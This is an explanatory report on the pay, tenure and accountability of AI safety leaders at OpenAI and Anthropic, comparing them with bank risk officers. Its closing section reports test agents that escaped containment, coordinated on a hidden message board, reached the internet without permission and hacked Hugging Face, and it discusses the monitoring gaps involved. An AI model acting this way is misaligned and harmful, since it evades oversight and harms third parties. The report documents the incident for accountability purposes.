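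A larger shareholding increases the financial difference between the choices but does not change which one pays better. With $100 million in shares, she would be $1.5 million better off releasing the model in the 1% case.

If she has an even chance of selling her shares before the accident, its average cost to her halves, and the break-even point for an accident that halves the share price rises from 4% to 8%. But if she can't sell for several years and the price soon recovers from the delay, the delay costs her very little. Long holding periods should therefore make shareholders more careful.

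They can't solve a deeper problem, which is that a share can lose no more than its whole value. An accident that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million could both bankrupt the company, and a shareholder would lose the same amount in each case. Equity may be a decent incentive to avoid ordinary product failures, such as a chatbot leaking customers' data, but it is a poor incentive to avoid the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

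Wealth can also make a safety leader more independent. Someone who owns $10 million in shares outright can afford to lose her job, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may keep quiet. She is less independent if much of her equity is still unvested, since she would lose that part by leaving. Fortune describes Anthropic as grappling with what could happen if the people it hires become extraordinarily rich.

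### How investors have reacted to a delay

The example assumes that a safety delay lowers the share price, but the price rose in the one recent case at a listed frontier AI company.

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors usually reacted this way, a safety leader with shares would profit from caution, so the conflict of interest would bias them towards delay rather than against it.

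One case can't establish that. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for slowing the whole industry and for mandatory outside testing, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of rules that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. He presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, and investors might respond very differently if a safety leader blocked a finished model for failing a test.

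Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also disclosed that it had delayed the main training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects these effects.

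Ordinary market movements can easily exceed the 2% in the example. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off of AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). A fall of that size would cost the safety leader with $10 million in shares about $1 million in a day, for reasons unrelated to her work. A 2% loss from a delay could still affect her judgement, even if she gets used to larger swings that she can't control, because she can avoid it by not recommending the delay.

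### What research on banks found

There seems to be no good study of how pay affects AI safety leaders, and there are too few of them for a statistical one. The closest evidence is about banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

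For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer:

- whether the bank has one;
- whether the officer is an executive officer;
- whether the officer is among the bank's five highest-paid executives;
- the officer's pay, leaving out stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay.

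The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average for all the banks. Ellul and Yerramilli used a standard statistical method to combine the six into an index, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk" in the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. That fall averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, its tail risk was 5.4% lower in a comparison across banks and 13.2% lower in a comparison of the same bank over time. The average loss on those days would shrink from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a useful but modest reduction.

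Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this result disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for a more complicated relationship between these holdings and the bank's size.

**Did strong risk officers cause the lower losses?** A cautious bank might both respect its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so its caution, rather than the officer, could explain the lower losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this idea. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which is consistent with fixed attitudes to risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed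 attitudes, and further tests suggested that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result either. Ellul and Yerramilli's view that both explanations are partly right and very hard to separate seems fair.

The evidence about pay is weaker. American companies had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in just 20.5% of cases. Ellul and Yerramilli estimated the other risk officers' pay at just below the fifth-highest earner's. Where a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay or a similar estimate. They argue that true pay was often lower, so their method makes the link between strong risk management and low risk harder to find. Even so, roughly four-fifths of the pay ratios are not based on what a risk officer earned. The main result also covers the whole index, not pay alone, so it can't show that a pay rise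 by itself would reduce losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli also did not test whether shares distort a risk officer's judgement, because their pay ratio leaves out the officer's stock and options. In a smaller sample of larger banks, they found no relationship between tail risk and how much a chief executive gained from a higher or more volatile share price. This is mildly reassuring about equity, but it may not apply to safety leaders, who are supposed to judge risk on its own rather than weigh it against profit as a chief executive does.

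The bank measure fits Anthropic poorly. If Kaplan is the officer and had the same 2025 salary as Dario Amodei, his pay ratio would be about 3.6%, compared with an average of 31.3% for the banks. He would look like a minor official by this measure, although he is one of the company's largest individual owners.

The harms also differ, because tail risk measures losses to a bank's shareholders, while the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company. Banks can also check a risk officer's judgement against long records of bad loans. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a safety leader could be too relaxed about risk for a long time before anyone noticed.

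The bank study still reasonably supports giving safety leaders high rank and good pay. But at AI companies, very high pay nearly always means equity. A safety leader paid only in cash would avoid the conflict of interest, but she might earn far less than the executives she has to challenge, and they might take her less seriously. A large cash salary, with any bonus set by the board, is probably the best compromise, though it would be expensive for a company competing with offers like Rao's.

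### How banks pay the people who check them

In 2009, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, set out the principle that banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. For example, a risk officer's bonus should not depend on the profits of the trading desk whose positions she reviews. The bank can instead reward her for finding problems early or writing good reports.

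Who sets the pay matters as much as how it is calculated. At many large financial institutions, the board's audit committee reviews the chief auditor's performance and approves the auditor's pay, as Brindisi and Gerboc note in the trade magazine *Bank Director*. This prevents the executives whose work the auditor reviews from cutting the auditor's pay over an unwelcome report. All banks must also consider how incentive pay may affect their safety and soundness, according to Banking Exchange's *Should CRO mean "compensation review officer"?*, which argues that risk officers should learn how these pay schemes work.

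OpenAI's job listing let the holder's pay change with company results, which would fit badly with the principle of independent pay. The same would be true of a Responsible Scaling Officer who is also a founder and gains when the whole business does well.

Banks also use deferral and clawback. Deferral means paying part of a bonus later, once it is clearer whether the work was good. The Financial Stability Board's standards suggest deferring around 40–60% of the variable pay of senior executives and others who materially affect a bank's risk, for at least three years. Clawback lets the bank take back money it has already paid.

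Suppose an AI company awards its safety leader a $600,000 bonus, with $300,000 paid immediately and $100,000 at the end of each of the next three years. Eighteen months later, an investigation finds that she ignored a clear warning about a model. The company can cancel the remaining $200,000, and a clawback clause could let it recover some or all of the $400,000 she has already received.

Vesting, like deferral, makes the employee wait, but usually under different conditions. According to Gerut, the Amodeis' new stock units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years if they stay at Anthropic. Waiting ties their wealth to the company's future, which should discourage very short-term decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to assess whether the Amodeis' past safety decisions were sound.

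Clawback rules for listed companies don't fill this gap. The rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022 covers incentive pay that executives received based on financial results the company later had to correct. A release that led to a disaster wouldn't trigger the rule if the company's accounts were accurate.

A clawback for safety failures would work better if it applied only to serious misconduct, such as concealing a test result, and protected anyone who gave honest advice that turned out to be wrong. If a leader lost money after any accident but gained nothing from a safe launch, she would have a strong incentive to object to everything, and colleagues would soon stop listening to her. She might also avoid writing down doubts that investigators could later use against her.

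### Tying executives' pay to safety

Pay could also give executives a reason to listen to the safety leader, but the reported terms at Anthropic don't. The Amodeis' 2026 stock units depend on their staying at the company and on it going public, according to Reuters, and neither condition is a safety target. The bonuses in OpenAI's listing depend on performance, which the listing doesn't define. It is unconfirmed whether either company privately links executives' pay to safety.

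In May 2024, after serious breaches of its systems, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards the company's security plans and milestones. Microsoft sells AI products and trains its own models, but the scheme covers cybersecurity in general, not whether an AI model is safe to release.

The idea would be harder to apply to AI safety. A company can check whether it has replaced an insecure login system by a certain date, but measuring whether a model has become less likely to help someone make a biological weapon is much harder. Executives could meet a vague target by choosing easier tests. Targets based on actions, such as completing every required test before a launch or fixing the faults that outside assessors find, would be safer. The board would have to set these targets and pay someone independent to check the results.

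Such a scheme has a large advantage over giving the safety leader shares. If the chief executive loses money by launching before the tests are complete, the safety leader need not be the only person with a reason to wait.

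## How long do safety leaders stay in their posts?

Among safety leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic with known start and end dates, the median completed stay in a post is about ten months. This probably underestimates how long someone taking such a job today will stay, because it excludes leaders who are still in their posts. A rough correction raises the figure to thirteen months. Both figures are short for deferred bonuses and long vesting schedules, which work best on people who stay for years.

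Three of the teams in the table no longer exist. OpenAI's Superalignment team researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The dates cover only the time each person held the post, and a dash marks a detail without a reliable source.

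| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months | Next position | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment co-lead | Ilya Sutskever | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | None; team closed |
| OpenAI, Superalignment co-lead | Jan Leike | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Team leader at Anthropic | None; team closed |
| OpenAI, senior adviser for AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | – | Oct 2024 | – | – | None; team closed |
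| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 | 9 | Research at OpenAI | Candela and Weng, at once |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Jul 2024 | About Apr 2025 | 9 | Other work at OpenAI | Scandinaro, after about 10 months |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Feb 2026 | In post on 11 Jul 2026; later status unconfirmed | – | – | – |
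| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | – | Nov 2024 | – | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab | Heidecke |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | Jul 2026 | About 20 | – | Jain, at once |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems (interim) | Saachi Jain | Jul 2026 | In charge of safety on 18 Aug 2026 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, head of Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Sep 2024 | Feb 2026 | 17 | Chief futurist | None; team closed |
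| OpenAI, chief futurist | Joshua Achiam | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | 5 | – | None announced by 8 Jul 2026 |
| OpenAI, head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar | – | Aug 2026 | Under 12 | – | – |
| OpenAI, VP of Research and Safety | Mia Glaese | Jul 2026 | No reported end | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | About Sep 2023 | Oct 2024 | 13 | Stayed at Anthropic | Kaplan, at once |
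| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | Oct 2024 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, alignment team leader | Jan Leike | May 2024 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – |

The table uses the release date of Anthropic's first policy as McCandlish's start date, on the assumption that he took the post then. Reliable dates are missing for the equivalent posts at Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, so any average from this table mostly describes OpenAI.

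### The typical stay, with and without the people still in post

Eight stays in the table have both a start and an end date. They lasted 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 13, 17 and about 20 months, with a median of 10. The median is still 10 if Bakalar's stay of under a year is included, or if Achiam's five months as chief futurist are excluded because forecasting the effects of AI isn't quite safety work. Seven of the eight stays were at OpenAI.

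Leaving out people still in post biases this figure downward because short stays finish first. Suppose a company appoints two safety leaders on the same day, and one leaves after nine months while the other stays for five years. Anyone who checks after two years will find only the nine-month stay completed and might conclude that nine months is normal. The table has the same problem because it starts in July 2023, so no completed stay in it could be longer than 41 months.

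Statisticians usually handle unfinished appointments with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person as a stayer for as long as they have been in post so far. For each month of tenure in which someone left, they work out what share of the people who had lasted that long stayed on, then multiply these shares together. The calculation below adds five unfinished appointments to the eight completed ones and assumes that Scandinaro, Jain, Glaese, Kaplan and Leike (at Anthropic) all still held their posts in December 2026.

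| Months in post | Appointments that had lasted this long | Ended at this point | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 55% |
| 13 | 5 | 1 | 44% |

The share falls below half at 13 months, which is the corrected median. This estimate is fragile, because it drops back to 10 months if Scandinaro's post ended in July 2026.

Published average tenures for chief risk officers and chief information security officers, the natural comparison, are of little use here unless they treat unfinished stays in the same way as these figures. OpenAI's other executives are a more direct comparison, and several of them also had short stays. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left less than a year into the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Barret Zoph, who ran enterprise sales, left five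 months after rejoining the company, Fortune (2026) reports. These cases are hand-picked, and Brad Lightcap, who left in August, had been a senior executive for years. Still, they make it hard to argue that only safety leaders have stays as short as ten months at OpenAI.

A safety leader who held a post only briefly may have worked at the company for years. When they left OpenAI, Heidecke had been there for about five years, Brundage for more than six and Achiam for nine. A company loses more when such people leave than when they move to another job within it, but both count the same in the median time in post.

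### Three heads of preparedness and a ten-month gap

OpenAI announced its preparedness team in October 2023, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nine months later, in July 2024, the company moved him to a research project on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over the team as part of an effort to unify the company's safety work. Weng already led safety systems, so for a few months she was involved in both the safeguards and the tests of whether they were good enough.

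Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela had given up the post of head of preparedness by April 2025 and moved to other work at the company. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework that month, so the new rules for handling the most dangerous models took effect at about the time the post became vacant.

OpenAI's head of preparedness post stayed empty for about ten months. During that time, no one had the whole programme as their main job, but the Safety Advisory Group continued to exist and other staff could run the tests, so models may still have been checked. OpenAI advertised the vacancy only at the end of December 2025 and filled it in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The public search took little more than a month. OpenAI may have been looking privately before that, or may have decided only late in the year that it needed a single head again.

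Three people held the post of head of preparedness at OpenAI between October 2023 and July 2026, and it was vacant for nearly a third of that time. Scandinaro still held it on 11 July, when Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company had a head of preparedness "on its roster".

### Safety systems and the July 2026 reorganisation

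The safety systems post has been more stable. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reports that Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021. He became head of safety systems in 2024, after Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company (Zeff, 2026). If he took over when Weng left, he held the post for about 20 months, which Stan (2026) rounds to two years in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. By either figure, this is the longest completed stay in the table.

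Heidecke's job included the tests for dangerous capabilities, so it overlapped with that of the head of preparedness. This may partly explain why OpenAI could leave the preparedness post empty for so long.

In the week of 6 July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen had just put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. Engadget described Glaese as Heidecke's replacement, but according to Zeff, Heidecke's role still existed and now reported to her.

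The change moved safety further from the chief executive for the second time in a few months. In the spring, Sam Altman handed direct oversight of safety to Chen, while security went to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an Intelligibberish blog post based on reporting by The Information. If that is right, the head of safety systems, who once led a function that Altman supervised directly, now has both Glaese and Chen between them and Altman.

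Distance from the chief executive matters less if the people in between are good at the work, and Glaese came to the job from alignment research. In his memo to staff, Chen also explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

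The memo doesn't explain why Heidecke left. Wong, in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, reports that he is leaving "following a reorganisation", which gives the order of events but not necessarily the cause. Someone may resign over losing direct access to top executives, or a company may reorganise because it knows that a senior person is about to leave.

Two OpenAI "safety chiefs" left in July, and a reader who saw only the headlines could easily take them for one person. On 9 July, a day before the news about Heidecke, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. This was Joshua Achiam, who had been chief futurist, studying the risks and benefits of more powerful AI, for less than six months. Qin Sheng (2026), in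 *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, a Chinese news report, gives the same date from Achiam's own announcement and adds that OpenAI had named no successor. Heidecke left at the end of the month, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the reorganisation.

The same commentary calls Heidecke the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, depending on how one counts. Axios has since added Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reported Bakalar's exit on 11 August. Whether Bakalar and Achiam count as safety leaders is debatable.

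### Does OpenAI still have a preparedness team?

In August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the company had disbanded its preparedness team, but not about how it had divided the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody seems to have lost a job over the change. OpenAI's statement lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the building of better models), but doesn't name the leaders for these subjects, who report to Jain.

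OpenAI can call these leaders a team because they share a manager and a purpose. The Financial Times, which has not withdrawn its report, can dispute that if each leader now works in a different group and has other duties. Constantin agrees with the newspaper's main point and argues that no single team has a complete view any more.

An organisation chart would probably settle most of this, but a few facts would be nearly as useful, such as whether anyone below Jain works full-time on catastrophic risk as a whole. That matters because some dangers span more than one subject. For example, a model that is good at both AI research and hacking might obtain computing power without permission and use it to improve itself. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each judge their own half of the risk tolerable.

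Scandinaro would be the obvious person to look at the combination, but Scandinaro's role after 11 July 2026 is unconfirmed. OpenAI mentioned Jain and the subject leaders in its statement but no head of preparedness. The omission proves little, since the statement was a two-sentence reply to a journalist. It is still odd, because naming a head would have been the simplest way to show that the team existed. OpenAI's legal rulebook of May 2026 gives the head of preparedness a right to propose changes. If the post has lapsed, the company will have to give that right to someone else or remove it.

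Jain's title is also slightly unclear. The August statement calls Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", which could mean that the appointment is permanent or that the spokesperson shortened the title.

### The teams OpenAI closed earlier

If the preparedness team did end in July 2026, it lasted 33 months, much longer than two of the three safety-related teams OpenAI had already closed.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a couple of days later, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. Leike went on to lead a new team at Anthropic, according to Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup*.

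OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned. Brundage said the team's economic research would move to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. He didn't specify where the rest of the team would go (Fortune, 2024), so it is hard to tell from outside how much of its work continued.

Mission Alignment was smaller and had a vaguer purpose. Data Phoenix describes part of its job as making sure that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with its stated mission. Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI called the closure routine reorganisation and said that the staff were doing similar work elsewhere. *OpenAI restructures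 mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports both the closure and Achiam's new title, which he held for five months.

In the first two cases, the leader left and the group then stopped being a separate team. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment first, and its leader left later. A team that closes after its leader resigns may have depended too much on one person. Closing a team while its leader is still there and willing to work is a clearer sign that the company doesn't want the team.

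### What outsiders can infer from a change

Reassignment is the easiest change to overinterpret. Madry's move suggests that OpenAI, or Madry, thought he would be more useful on reasoning research. It doesn't suggest that preparedness had stopped mattering, since two senior people took over at once. Candela's move nine months later looks worse because OpenAI then left the post empty for ten months while its models improved quickly. The company had at least decided that it could manage without anyone in the post. How soon a successor arrives, and how senior that person is, are therefore better evidence of how much a company values the work than the reassignment is.

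A company that closes a team no longer wants a separate group with its own leader and its own claim on resources, but the work may or may not continue elsewhere. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information in 2024 that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

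One way to judge such a merger is to list the old team's tasks and check who does each one a year later. Ordinary research usually continues, because researchers take their projects with them. Warning executives that the company is drifting from its mission is more likely to stop, because nobody on the new team has to do it. OpenAI may therefore have lost more by closing Mission Alignment than the transfer of seven people suggests, although such a small team may never have had much influence.

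Readers can infer little about a company from a resignation alone. Sutskever and Leike led the same team and left OpenAI within days of each other, yet Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe AGI, while Leike criticised its priorities. Outsiders also can't always tell a resignation from a dismissal. One person familiar with OpenAI's 2026 departures told Axios that people saw them as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, and a leader who left for other reasons would struggle to disprove that.

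A cluster of exits is more informative than a single one, but only when compared with what is happening in the rest of the company. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar, who all worked on safety, left OpenAI within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Around the same time, the company also lost Dresser, Lightcap and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who stepped down for health reasons. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios attributes the changes mostly to a new strategy under Brockman. A company-wide shake-up is therefore a likelier explanation for much of the cluster than a revolt among safety leaders, though a safety leader could well have left because the shake-up changed their job.

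## Who is held responsible when safety work fails?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By early December, OpenAI had published a long account of what went wrong, and several authorities were investigating. None had announced a fine, and OpenAI had not publicly blamed any named person.

"Responsible" can mean three things. A person can have the task of preventing a failure, such as keeping test models off the internet. A person can have to explain the failure afterwards to a board, a regulator or the public. And a person or company can bear a consequence, such as a dismissal, a lost bonus or a fine. These responsibilities often fall on different people. For example, a chief executive might explain a mistake that an engineer was supposed to prevent, while the shareholders pay for it. Short tenures make this split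 more likely, because a safety leader who stays ten months may have left before a safeguard introduced in that time fails.

### Who had the task of containing the agents?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first missed warning to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had caused an outage. Its security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

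Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online, and they began breaking into Hugging Face around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

At least three tasks had gone badly: passing on the May warning, deciding that the tests were safe to restart, and monitoring the agents. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

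OpenAI doesn't name the person responsible for any of these tasks, and its published account lists only the company as author. Security, research and safety had different heads, so several executives could have been responsible for part of the work. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving in the same week that engineers were rebuilding the system the agents had exploited. The timing was probably a coincidence, but it makes it even harder to identify who was responsible, because the safety teams were changing leaders during the days when containment mattered most.

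OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". If these rules needed clarifying, probably no single person was clearly in charge before.

One of OpenAI's new rules lets fairly junior engineers stop a dangerous test on their own judgement, although no safety leader there can stop a release that way. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

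### Who investigated, and what did they explain?

OpenAI's executives explained the incident publicly, at least in outline. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident" on social media the day the company disclosed its role (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In August, Jakub Pachocki added that the company had underestimated the model.

The detailed explanations came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation, which it had checked with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

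METR's investigation was a real check on OpenAI. METR found that around 1,200 agents had worked together through the message board and that around 700 had taken part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). But as the investigation's title indicates, it covered the agents' behaviour, not which managers had made which decisions. METR also had no right of access. Mission Local points out that California's law does not require companies to hire outside auditors, and that the investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it.

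OpenAI's own report describes in considerable detail how the agents got out, but not who heard about the May warning, who agreed to restart the tests in July, or whether anyone objected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to find out who was responsible. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so some of these details may still come out.

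Leaving names out is reasonable because engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission won't end up in a newspaper, and investigators need those admissions to prevent the next accident. A company can still protect junior staff while saying which executive was in charge, and it can give its board the full story in private. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received a full account.

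### Did anyone bear a consequence?

OpenAI says that the August pause in training, and the work that went with it, came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The break-in was one reason for these measures, and Astra's skill at cyberattacks was the other. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

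No executive is publicly known to have lost a job or a bonus over the failure. Heidecke left that month, but he had told staff he was leaving before OpenAI discovered the attack, so his exit can't have been a response to it. OpenAI may have disciplined people privately and has no general duty to announce that.

The only dismissals publicly linked to the incident are those of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had helped investigate it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI announced in October that it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, while Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI replied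 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The public evidence isn't enough to settle that dispute. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, it dismissed the three over how they handled information, so nobody has publicly been held responsible for the failure to contain the agents. This may discourage employees from helping with the next investigation.

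### What does the law require?

The main laws on frontier AI impose their duties on companies. None of the four sets of rules below makes a named safety leader personally liable when safety work fails.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to the duties behind it | No public decision |
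| EU AI Act | The company that provides the model | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None; it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

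European penalties can be much larger than California's. A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than two years' pay at the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Penalties for several violations would add up, but a large developer could easily afford quite a few.

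**The European code** has the most to do with how a company organises its safety posts. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties on the most serious risks. One of its commitments covers who is responsible for these risks, and signatories must define four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
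- Ownership of the risk, including the response to serious incidents, belongs to the executives who run research or products.
- Support and monitoring belong to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance belongs to internal or external auditors.

This is close to the three lines of defence that banks use. A company can organise the roles differently, but it is presumed to comply only if the monitoring executive does not also run research or product development. It is unconfirmed who holds that role at OpenAI under the code. If it is Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety there, the company would seem to fall outside the presumption and would have to justify its arrangement in some other way.

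Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. That includes letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving those who assess it enough independence, and protecting whistleblowers. These promises help a safety leader who needs a budget, because a refusal could become a compliance problem. But they are hard to enforce, since almost any company can claim its culture is healthy.

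OpenAI's rulebook of May 2026 shows how a company can formally meet such duties without naming an individual. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the European code. OpenAI may have named individuals in documents it sent to regulators, but the public version assigns responsibility only to companies.

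**The European Commission's first cases** may test how far the AI Act reaches. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

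Both companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during internal tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. OpenAI's defence may be weaker than it looks, because the unreleased model was not the only one involved. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same month, and a product that customers are using is harder to describe as pure research.

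California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law does not cover the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

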